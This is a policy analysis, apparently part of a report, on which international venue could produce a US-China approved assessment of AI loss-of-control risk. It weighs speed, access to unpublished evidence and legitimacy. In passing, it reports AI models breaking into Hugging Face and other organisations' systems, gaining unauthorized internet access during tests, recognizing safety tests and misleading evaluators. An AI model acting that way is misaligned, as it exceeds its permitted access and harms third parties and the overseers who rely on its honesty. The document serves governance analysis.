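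Even on the generous reading, the agreement would be an awkward venue for the assessment. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a legal commentary on the published text, notes that it covers only cooperation between governments and that American agencies must clear technological projects among themselves first. The agreement does not protect AI companies, which hold most of the unpublished evidence. The officials responsible for it are also different from those in the SI Dialogue. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's science ministry run the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

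Since 2011 Congress has used annual spending laws to bar that White House office and NASA from bilateral work with China. The rule, known as the Wolf Amendment, allows an activity if the agency consults the FBI and certifies that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The rule does not apply to the Treasury or the Commerce Department, so Bessent's staff and the testers at CAISI could take part.

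US export regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the conversation takes place in Washington. They exempt published information, so a group that relied on published papers would be unlikely to need a license, but one that exchanged unpublished details of how a closed model behaves might need one.

None of these rules forbids a joint assessment. The SI Dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and the governments could attach an expert group to it without using the science agreement. But an American agency that did not want to join could easily find a legal reason to decline.

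### China's preferred venues

China voted for the Panel's members. Its delegate then urged them to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". China's support for the Panel does not mean that it supports an assessment of loss of control, which would have to compete with capacity-building for the Panel's time.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China has traditionally preferred the UN as a venue for AI talks. It also saw the creation of China's AI Safety and Development Association as a sign that Beijing was willing to engage in other venues.

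The World AI Cooperation Organization launched in Shanghai in July 2026, giving China a venue of its own. At the launch, Xi praised openness and called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". He raised human control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen, so it is now a settled part of his public position. But China's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

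According to Tsinghua CISS, some people in Washington saw the organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. They would be very unlikely to accept a risk assessment it hosted. The organization could still affect the negotiations, because if Beijing disliked Washington's offer, it could sponsor an account of AI risks there with friendlier governments.

Chinese officials have been vague about what they want from the SI Dialogue. In an English commentary, Tsinghua CISS complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. The most detailed Chinese terms came from a social media post.

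### The post of 30 August

Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV), published the post three weeks before the September talks. The account often signals official thinking, but its posts are not government statements. This one was mainly an attack on Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) began by contrasting Amodei's promises of cured diseases with public anxiety about AI in the United States and a Chinese ministry's charge that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' data abroad without consent.

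It then set two conditions for talks:

- **A shared line.** The participants must jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", as Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) translates the post.
- **Equal rules.** The United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The post suggested that Washington investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish how their "identification mechanisms" work and subject them to outside audits.

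The demand for a shared line is close to a request for a joint assessment, because someone has to judge which capabilities are dangerous and how strong the evidence is. A joint expert group would directly address the post's complaint that Americans were making these judgments alone.

The post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, in the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. Joint testing could mean testing the same models together, which would require access that American companies do not give, or running the same tests separately, as suggested for the bilateral group. Either way, the mention of regulation would worry the Trump administration. An assessment would give China a shared judgment about dangerous capabilities without committing the United States to regulate anything.

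Beijing's demand for equal rules turned out to be less firm than it sounded. Bloomberg reported that the United States had to meet it before any "substantive" discussions. The Center for American Progress argued that the United States had mostly done so, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems generous, since these were state actions and the federal licensing rules remained secret. Vice-Premier He Lifeng still met Bessent in New York on 20 September, and the two sides agreed to continue (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing may apply the condition more strictly if asked to sign a text.

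### What Washington would fear from signing

The Trump administration would mainly worry that people would use its approval to argue for slowing AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. If the White House approved a finding that loss of control was becoming more likely, the letter's signatories and the members of Congress who are demanding hearings would quote it immediately.

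The United States would also worry about global rules, because a foreign government could cite an American-approved finding in the UN as proof that even Washington saw the need for regulation. The governments could add a sentence saying that acceptance creates no duty to act, as in the invented example of adoption by reference. That would protect the United States legally, but it would not stop anyone from quoting the finding.

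These fears should be weaker for narrow findings about how models behave. A finding that some models recognize safety tests would give officials a reason to improve their tests, which the administration already wants to discuss with China. The administration would find it much harder to approve a finding about the pace of development.

### What Beijing would fear from signing

Experts can single out a country without naming it. China's leading models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are mostly open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed. Suppose the experts wrote that "developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it." That is true of every open-weight model, but the Trump administration has considered acting against Chinese ones and could cite the finding to justify doing so.

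They could balance the finding with one about closed models, such as "outsiders cannot check how developers use their models internally." The evidence for this second finding would be mostly American, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third parties. Each government would then dislike one finding but could point to the other. Beijing may also be less attached to open weights than it appears. Some experts interpreted Xi's Shanghai speech as a hint that China might restrict its own open models if they caused security problems.

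Beijing's other fear is that Washington could present its chip export limits as a safety measure if experts found that models trained with more computing power tend to be more dangerous. The CCTV-affiliated post described American proposals for "control" as a way to make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define. Two weeks later, Amodei published an essay that called for both a slowdown and measures to restrict China's AI development. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Chinese officials understandably suspect that safety warnings and containment go together, since this essay contained both.

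The Chinese government has a good reason to take part. Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing privately worries about Mythos, a closed American model that it cannot examine. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrolled model from a hurried American laboratory more than an uncontrolled Chinese one. A joint assessment could lead the US government to endorse findings about such American models.

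### Distillation

On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent had earlier raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry had responded by accusing critics of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

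This dispute could cause trouble for any venue that handles new test results. To show that a model hides its abilities, testers may want to share long records of its output, which a competitor could also use for distillation. American officials might therefore let testers share only scores and summaries, and Chinese experts might then refuse to endorse findings they could not check.

The evidence is also uneven. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, but Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. American scientists can easily check findings about Chinese models, while many Chinese scientists cannot legitimately check findings about American ones. An assessment that relied on the easiest tests to run could include too many Chinese examples.

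Each government has also begun to treat the other country's AI as a security threat. Tsinghua CISS reports that Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database labeled a flaw in it a "backdoor". It also reports that American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. If experts had to rule on accusations like these, they would probably split by nationality, as the seismologists did in 1959. The assessment's mandate should therefore exclude distillation and claims about particular products.

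### Chip controls

US rules on chip sales to China have changed direction within a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms for some sales. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government took a share of the revenue. According to Fudan University, the testing made China more worried about tampering. In November Washington tightened its limits again, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that Bessent's department helped draft the new curbs. China would therefore have to trust Bessent on shared risks while his department works on the measures China most resents.

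So far neither dispute has stopped the talks. Bessent and He met 12 days after the distillation accusation, and Trump and Xi met three days after the November chip limits. According to the Chinese account, the two leaders pledged more cooperation on AI. But a meeting commits neither side to much. Gewirtz recalled that Beijing first resisted discussing AI safety with the Biden administration, then concluded that putting it on the agenda had no major downside. Approving a finding would have a downside, so China might ask for something in return.

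The most obvious thing for China to ask for in return for its approval is easier access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the United States should reject, as it did in 2024, any deal that eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It also noted that China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's. If scientists in both countries are already getting similar results, China has less reason to treat its approval as a concession. Keeping chips out of the assessment's mandate would help, but Beijing could still suspend the work in protest at a new export rule.

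### Likely responses at each venue

The bilateral group has the best chance of attracting both governments, because it would extend talks they have already agreed to and would not need approval from a body that either distrusts. The UN Panel has the worst chance, because the United States voted against its membership. American scientists will probably keep serving on the panel, but their participation would not amount to White House approval.

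The Safety Report falls in between, because China has stayed involved and the United States has not. Both governments could easily tolerate parallel academy studies, because neither would have to commit itself until the studies were finished. For the same reason, letting the studies begin would reveal little about whether they would approve the findings.

The table's third column records what governments or their representatives have said or done, except for the CCTV-affiliated post, which is only a signal. The likely responses are inferences.

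| Venue | Government | On record | Likely response | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral expert group | United States | Agreed to the SI Dialogue; open to discussing shared risks; refuses to pause | Would send experts; might approve narrow findings without policy advice | A G20 announcement in December giving the dialogue a text to write |
| | China | Agreed to the dialogue; a CCTV-affiliated post called for a jointly drawn line and joint testing | Would join if the group also examined closed American models | New chip limits, or the end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 |
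| UN Panel | United States | Voted against the members; called the Panel an overreach | Would refuse to approve its findings | Active American participation in the May 2027 Dialogue in New York |
| | China | Voted for the members; wants capacity-building treated as a core issue | Would accept general findings | A brief that focused on the dangers of open-weight models |
| Safety Report | United States | Commented on earlier editions; declined to back the 2026 one | Would decline again, unless it had requested the text | A new American nominee to the advisory panel |
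| | China | Had a nominee on the 2026 advisory panel | Might accept some findings and record reservations on others | A host outside the British government; Chinese developers among the reviewers |
| Academy studies | United States | No stated position on parallel studies; canceled many academy contracts in 2025 | Would allow a study but might not fund it or accept its findings | Sponsorship by a federal agency, or a request from the new Congress in 2027 |
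| | China | No stated position on parallel studies | Would allow a study if both sides set the questions | Approval of a matching project by the engineering academy's Party group |

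## Which venue is fast enough and can see unpublished evidence?

The bilateral expert group is the venue both governments are most likely to join, but nobody has set it up yet, so it would start months behind the UN Panel and the Safety Report. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly the evidence changes and whether the group could see evidence that the others could not.

### Time spent writing and time spent waiting

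| Text | Time taken | Government approval |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's preliminary report | 10 months from the Panel's creation (August 2025 to July 2026) | None |
| Safety Report's interim edition | 6 months (November 2023 to May 2024) | None |
| Safety Report's full editions | 13 months apart (January 2025 and February 2026) | None |
| Ordinary study by the US academies | Usually 18 months to 2 years | None |
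| Fast-track study by the US academies | About 6 weeks in one case (August to September 2025) | None |
| IPCC assessment | 5 to 7 years | Included |

More than half of the UN Panel's ten months went on choosing its members, whose terms began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara. They released their report four and a half months later and spent only about six weeks writing it. The first full report should be ready to inform the New York Dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila (2026). A new bilateral group might also need several months to agree on its members and mandate before it could start writing.

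The Safety Report's short updates are faster than its full editions. The first update, which the UK government published in October 2025, gives a top score of 26 percent on Humanity's Last Exam as of August, so some of its evidence was only about two months old. By the time the UN Panel reported in July 2026, the top score was 45 percent.

The fast-track academy study reviewed the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. The academies paid for it themselves, so they did not have to wait for a sponsor, and they could draw on decades of earlier climate assessments. A committee on loss of control would have much less earlier work to draw on and would probably need longer than six weeks.

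Only the IPCC's timetable includes government approval. The approval session lasts days, but the cutoff for new evidence comes long before it. In the latest round, the working group on physical science accepted papers until the end of January 2021, and governments approved its summary in early August. That six-month gap is tolerable for climate science but would be long for AI.

A month spent on approval does more harm than a month spent writing, because scientists can add new evidence while they write, but once officials have the text, they have to review it again after any addition. Officials may also take a long time. It is still unclear whether the two governments held the exchange they had promised for November, so the 30-day limit suggested for approving a Safety Report update looks optimistic.

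The scientists could reduce the damage by publishing a short, dated note on new evidence alongside the approved text. The note would not need government approval, so it could appear on the same day.

### What nine months does to a finding

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If nine months passed between an assessment's evidence cut-off and its approval, the best score would have moved by

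14 × 9/12 = 10.5 points,

so the approved text would be about 10 points behind.

Actual scores give a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index with 150 points in August 2025. By late April 2026, eight and a half months later, its GPT-5.5 Pro had reached almost 162. The difference is too large to be measurement error, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the newer model starts at 159.

Epoch AI's index scores how well models perform tasks, not how often they disobey instructions or how easily people can stop them, so ten points on it do not measure danger. A more capable model could be safer if its developer had also improved its training and monitoring. But the index does show that the models described in the text would no longer be the best, and officials would have to ask whether each finding still applied.

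Some findings would remain true despite the delay. "Some models recognize safety tests" would hold even if later models did not recognize them, because the finding is only that the behavior exists, but "No current model can evade monitoring for long" could become false with the next release. Reassuring findings tend to be like the second example, so they should expire sooner than warnings, perhaps after six months instead of a year.

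The October update, for example, said that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories. If two governments had approved that sentence nine months later, in July 2026, they would have done so just as OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The sentence would still have described the earlier studies fairly, but an official could have taken it to mean that nothing had yet gone wrong outside the laboratory.

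The delay also affects which models a finding applies to. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, came out in July 2026 and scored about five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out in June. At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. So after nine months, a finding about the best closed models might well apply to models that anyone can download, which would make the finding more important.

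### The incidents of July 2026

Much of the evidence on loss of control starts as private company records. Some of it became public quickly in July 2026, and the dates show how much a venue with confidential access might have gained.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test.

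Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. It notified the organizations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither company's July announcement mentions briefing a government.

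The first accounts left out a lot. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August, alongside a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study AI risks. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed models getting unapproved internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood what this meant. A panel with full access to OpenAI's managers might therefore have learned nothing about this access in June.

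The UN Panel's July report came out about two weeks before the disclosures, but a thematic brief could have covered them in the autumn. At the previous year's pace, the Safety Report could have published an update based on the August reports by late October. An ordinary academy study begun in August 2026 would appear in 2028, though a fast-track study might have been ready by the end of 2026.

A bilateral group could have asked OpenAI for a briefing in late July, about five weeks before the full reports. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief China on the incident, and quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that honestly showing China what the American side had observed was a strong way to influence it. By the time Bessent met He Lifeng on 20 September, however, the reports were public, so the group's advantage would have been the chance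 to ask questions and see records that the companies had not published. Anthropic, for example, promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others for the time being to protect the organizations affected.

Published reports are much less useful for finding out how often such things happen. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Scientists assessing loss of control would want to know how many of these involved a model acting against its instructions, how many the monitors caught, and whether the rate was rising. They cannot learn this from two detailed incident reports or a collection of laboratory tests. Someone has to count the cases inside each company, using the same definition at all of them.

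### Britain's word on a secret finding

Governments sometimes publish a conclusion and keep the evidence secret. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without giving details, that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat, but he would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

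Two days after Whitehouse spoke, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

A government can therefore vouch for a finding without explaining it. The same procedure could work for loss of control. If an American laboratory found that a model had defeated its monitoring, officials could confirm the finding in a sentence and withhold the technique, which others might copy. But it is unclear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on what the Americans told them, and outsiders have to trust both governments.

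Beijing has much less reason to do so. Britain has shared intelligence with the United States for decades, but China would wonder whether the NSA had used the weaknesses before announcing them. None of the public statements mentions a briefing for China. If China's Ministry of State Security confirmed a secret finding, Washington would be just as reluctant to approve it on that basis.

Chinese officials could still get some evidence from how the Americans responded to the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography in several years but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to replace theirs faster. These steps are expensive and would make little sense if the discovery were invented. Beijing might reasonably conclude that the weaknesses are real and start replacing its own systems, but formally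 endorsing an American finding would be a much bigger step.

Cryptographers can partly overcome this kind of distrust. A skeptic can create a new secret key and challenge whoever claims to have an attack to break it. If the attack is practical enough to carry out, breaking the key shows that it works without revealing how. Findings about AI behavior are rarely so easy to verify. Chinese experts could write new tasks for an American model and ask for the results, but they would still have to trust the Americans to run the tasks properly and report everything.

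For joint approval, secret evidence is best used by one government to tell the other where to look, so that each can test its own models. If both find the same problem, they can approve the finding based on their own results. If they cannot do this, the text should say which government is vouching for the evidence and that the other has not seen it. The quarrel over American seismic data in 1959 is a reason not to expect Beijing to accept more than this.

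### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They work in its offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the relevant evidence itself, because some of it could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the US government has at least publicly supported the idea.

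OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company, each on an agreed subject. They can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already run a similar pilot with several companies at once, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. An international assessment could require the same statement from everyone who supplied unpublished evidence. Readers would then know whether the missing material might have changed the answer, even though they could not see it.

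Any of the four venues can already use what these evaluators publish. The assessment's writers could learn more by sending the evaluators questions. For example, they might ask every embedded team how many times a model had acted against its instructions in the past six months and how often monitoring had caught it. The evaluators would send back the numbers, an explanation of how they counted and a statement about redactions, and no confidential record would leave the company. Their answers would provide part of the count that nobody outside the companies can now make.

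The companies would have to agree, and the arrangements are very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without them, a company's high count might only mean that it had let its evaluators look harder.

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing. METR still has these ties, though its openness about them counts in its favor.

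Chinese officials would also object that METR is American. Embedded evaluators partly meet the CCTV-affiliated post's demand for outside audits, but they do not give China anyone it trusts inside the companies. None of these arrangements covers a Chinese developer either, so an assessment that used them would have a good deal of evidence about American failures and little about Chinese ones. China might welcome that at first, but the United States would not approve the result. Evaluators inside Chinese companies would have to answer the same questions.

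### The four venues compared

The estimates below assume that scientists finish a short text two months after the evidence cut-off, as they did for parts of the October update. They also assume that officials take one or two months to accept or decline findings, or two to four months if they can edit them. The academies need an extra month or two to exchange results and write their joint note. These are guesses about governments that have never approved such a text, and either could take far longer.

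| Venue | Preparation | From cut-off to approval | Points behind on the index | Unpublished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report update, with recorded reservations | Little; the series already exists | 3–4 months | 4–5 | Comments from companies; answers from embedded evaluators |
| UN Panel brief, with separate statements by the two governments | A request for the brief | 3–4 months | 4–5 | Whatever companies or governments volunteer |
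| Bilateral expert group | Members, mandate and clearing offices | 4–6 months | 5–7 | Government briefings; results of agreed tests; answers from embedded evaluators |
| Fast-track academy studies | Sponsors and two committees | 4–6 months | 5–7 | What companies share with each country's committee |

The UN Panel would lose its advantage if the whole General Assembly had to endorse its findings. An ordinary academy study would take too long to describe current models, but it could still settle definitions and judge testing methods, which change more slowly.

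The UK AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Safety Report, also tests frontier models. In August it reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during its testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Safety Report's writers could ask the institute for results it had not yet published. China is likely to be uneasy about the report's British ties, so the writers would need to identify those results clearly.

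A bilateral group could see the most unpublished evidence, because it alone would have officials from both countries who could arrange briefings. But each briefing would need their governments' permission, and neither government has yet offered to share unpublished test results. Until one does, the group would rely largely on the same public reports as the Safety Report, and would get its text approved later.

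## Whose acceptance would the assessment need?

Unpublished evidence would make some readers more likely to accept an assessment and others less likely. An intelligence officer will take a finding more seriously if its writers have seen company records, but a scientist in Nairobi cannot check a finding that depends on those records. No venue would satisfy everyone, so the two governments would have to decide whose acceptance they need.

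### Sound, relevant and fair

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, tried to explain why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They studied groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that advice needs three qualities:

- Credibility: the audience thinks the evidence and reasoning meet scientific standards.
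- Salience: the information bears on a choice the audience faces, and arrives in time to affect it.
- Legitimacy: the audience thinks the process was unbiased and took account of the people it affects.

Legitimacy here means the fairness of the process, not general acceptance. Qualities such as legitimacy and credibility depend on who is judging. For example, a state geologist's survey can be credible to the state government but not to the farmers whose wells it describes.

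An audience will reject a report that does very well on two of the three qualities but badly on the third, and accept one that does moderately well on all three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because its scientists asked questions that had little interest for the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored the answers. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

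Relevance, credibility and fairness can conflict. Letting officials help choose the questions makes a report more relevant, but scientists may suspect the officials of influencing the findings too. Excluding officials protects credibility, but the scientists may then study something nobody in government needs to know. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer but can change what the report covers. If 40 governments helped plan a study of loss of control, many would reasonably ask for a chapter on access to computing power, and the report would be less useful to an official trying to set a threshold for incident alerts.

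The three qualities can also rise together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers told scientists what they wanted an aquifer model to show, such as the effect of a cap on pumping. Local technicians supplied well readings, and the scientists kept control of the research and its peer review. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later journal article, also concluded that advice works better when its producers raise all three qualities at once. But Cash and colleagues had no formula for the right balance, and their cases did not involve military rivals.

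### Four audiences

Security officials in Washington and Beijing could stop an approval before it reached either president, so the assessment would need their acceptance first. They would ask whether the findings bear on threats they already track. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by a security-policy center in Geneva, names four dangers that worry the major powers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot predict or control. The last is the most disputed, so a finding about agents that break into networks would be more likely to persuade these officials than one about loss of control in general. They would consider the process fair mostly if the other side had disclosed as much as they had.

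Scientists want methods they can check and authors who were free to disagree. They cannot veto an approval, but if most specialists dismissed the findings, the governments would have agreed on findings of little value.

Other countries would look first at who took part in the assessment. Many would also prefer that it cover a different subject. GCSP notes that India and much of the Global South care most about who can use frontier models and on what terms. Still, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

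Whether an approval lasts depends most on each country's public and legislature. Congress and about a dozen state legislatures are debating which models to regulate and which incidents developers must report, so American legislators could use an agreed account of what counts as loss of control. Some would still object that Chinese officials were involved. China's legislature rarely challenges the Party leadership, but the public would be a problem for Beijing because state-backed media, which called Amodei's warnings fearmongering, would have to explain why China now accepted a similar warning.

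### Whom each venue would convince

These judgments are inferences from each venue's design and record, since nobody has surveyed the four audiences.

| Venue | Would convince most easily | Would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral expert group | Security officials in both capitals | Other countries; scientists who cannot see the evidence; members of Congress who distrust a text negotiated with Beijing |
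| UN Panel | Other countries; many scientists | American security officials; members of Congress who share the administration's distrust of the UN |
| Safety Report | Scientists; US allies that nominate advisers | The Trump administration; some developing countries |
| Academy studies | Legislators at home; American scientists | Other countries; security officials who need an answer quickly |

The bilateral group and the UN Panel have almost opposite strengths. The bilateral group could discuss a secret test if it met behind closed doors, but that would do little to reassure governments without a seat. The Panel's 40 members come from every region, which reassures other countries but gives the White House no particular reason to listen to the Panel.

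Academy studies would be most widely accepted in the United States and China, where each government already takes advice from its academies. Scientists elsewhere might doubt the Chinese half because of the Chinese academies' ties to the state. The Safety Report offers the most to specialists, but its reach among developing countries is less certain. Researchers are preparing a separate Global South State of AI Safety Report, which suggests that some think the existing reports leave gaps.

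### The dispute over exclusion

The argument for leaving other countries out is that the United States and China are the ones that need to agree, because their companies would have to change course. American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading models, and Chatham House, a British think tank, says the two countries together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Other countries give up nothing by staying out, since an assessment creates no duties for anyone.

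Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argued for inclusion in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), published the day the UN Panel reported. She contrasted the Panel with the G7 summit in June, where heads of state and technology executives sat at the table while the rest of the world looked on. She argued that durable cooperation needs a scientific foundation that countries build together, citing the UN aviation agency, whose common rules helped reduce accident rates. The science must also be open enough for others to debate and revise. A closed bilateral group would meet neither condition, because most countries would be absent and their scientists could not check its work.

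UN Secretary-General António Guterres has taken a similar position. In Shanghai in July he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", as UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports. In November he told the Security Council that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not press the point as hard.

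Defenders of a two-country text can reply that Guterres was talking about governing AI, whereas an assessment does not impose rules on anyone. They can also answer Finlay by pointing out that CERN, the European physics laboratory she praised as a model of shared science, began with 12 European states and admitted others later.

But whoever describes a danger influences what governments do about it. If two countries define loss of control, they also largely settle which incidents deserve an alert. Rivalry would give outsiders some protection, since China would block a finding that helped only American companies, and the United States would block one that helped only Chinese companies. Neither would have much reason, though, to block a finding that helped both and hurt everyone else. Suppose the experts wrote that only developers with very large computing clusters can test frontier models safely.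 Both governments might welcome that claim, and a laboratory in Brazil would have no representative there to ask for the evidence.

Exclusion can also make the findings wrong. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, Canadian scientists estimated their size partly from the offshore fleet's catches, which suggested that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were seeing their catches fall, but the scientists had no comparable way to include this evidence. An AI assessment could go wrong in the same way if its evidence came only from tests in English and Chinese, and the models' safeguards worked less well in Swahili or Bengali. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, said at the Bletchley summit in 2023 that with only Euro-Atlantic countries and China present, "we would miss stuff", Quartz reported.

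Supporters of two-country approval can also reasonably reply that scientists can collect evidence from Brazil or Kenya without giving either government a veto. The objection is therefore much stronger if the two countries draft the text in private than if they approve a text that others helped to inform.

### US allies and the Manchester Compact

The assessment would be awkward for America's allies, many of which nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report that Washington declined to back, and which might now have to accept an assessment that Washington had agreed with Beijing. Some allies are ready to go further than either government. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and a Finnish minister said that a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

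Britain wants to bring such countries together with both powers. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
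- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact would be a political agreement rather than an assessment, but it could bring an assessment to a wider audience because the G20 includes both powers, several US allies and large developing countries such as India and Brazil. Britain has some relevant experience, having signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 with the United States, China, the EU and 25 other countries. By 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders were regularly praising the Bletchley summit. Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help governments without their own testers judge the evidence.

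In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's leaders told him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The UN Panel said much the same about AI agents in July. Two scientific bodies with different sponsors have reached similar conclusions, though they probably read many of the same studies.

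American opposition is the main obstacle. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that G20 ministers backed the US position in September. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urging governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm. India's prime minister went against the Trump administration's position when he proposed a global AI compact with human oversight at the 2025 G20 summit, as Deccan Herald noted. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact.

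Tying an assessment to the Compact would also risk drawing its evidence into policy disputes. A government that disliked independent checks on its developers would have a reason to dispute the evidence for the four guardrails, much as Soviet scientists defended the 1958 report because a test ban depended on it. Britain could reduce the risk by putting the findings in a separate annex that governments could accept without joining the Compact. Even then, most countries would have no seat, including Barbados, which hosted the November summit but is not in the G20.

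### Endorsement after approval

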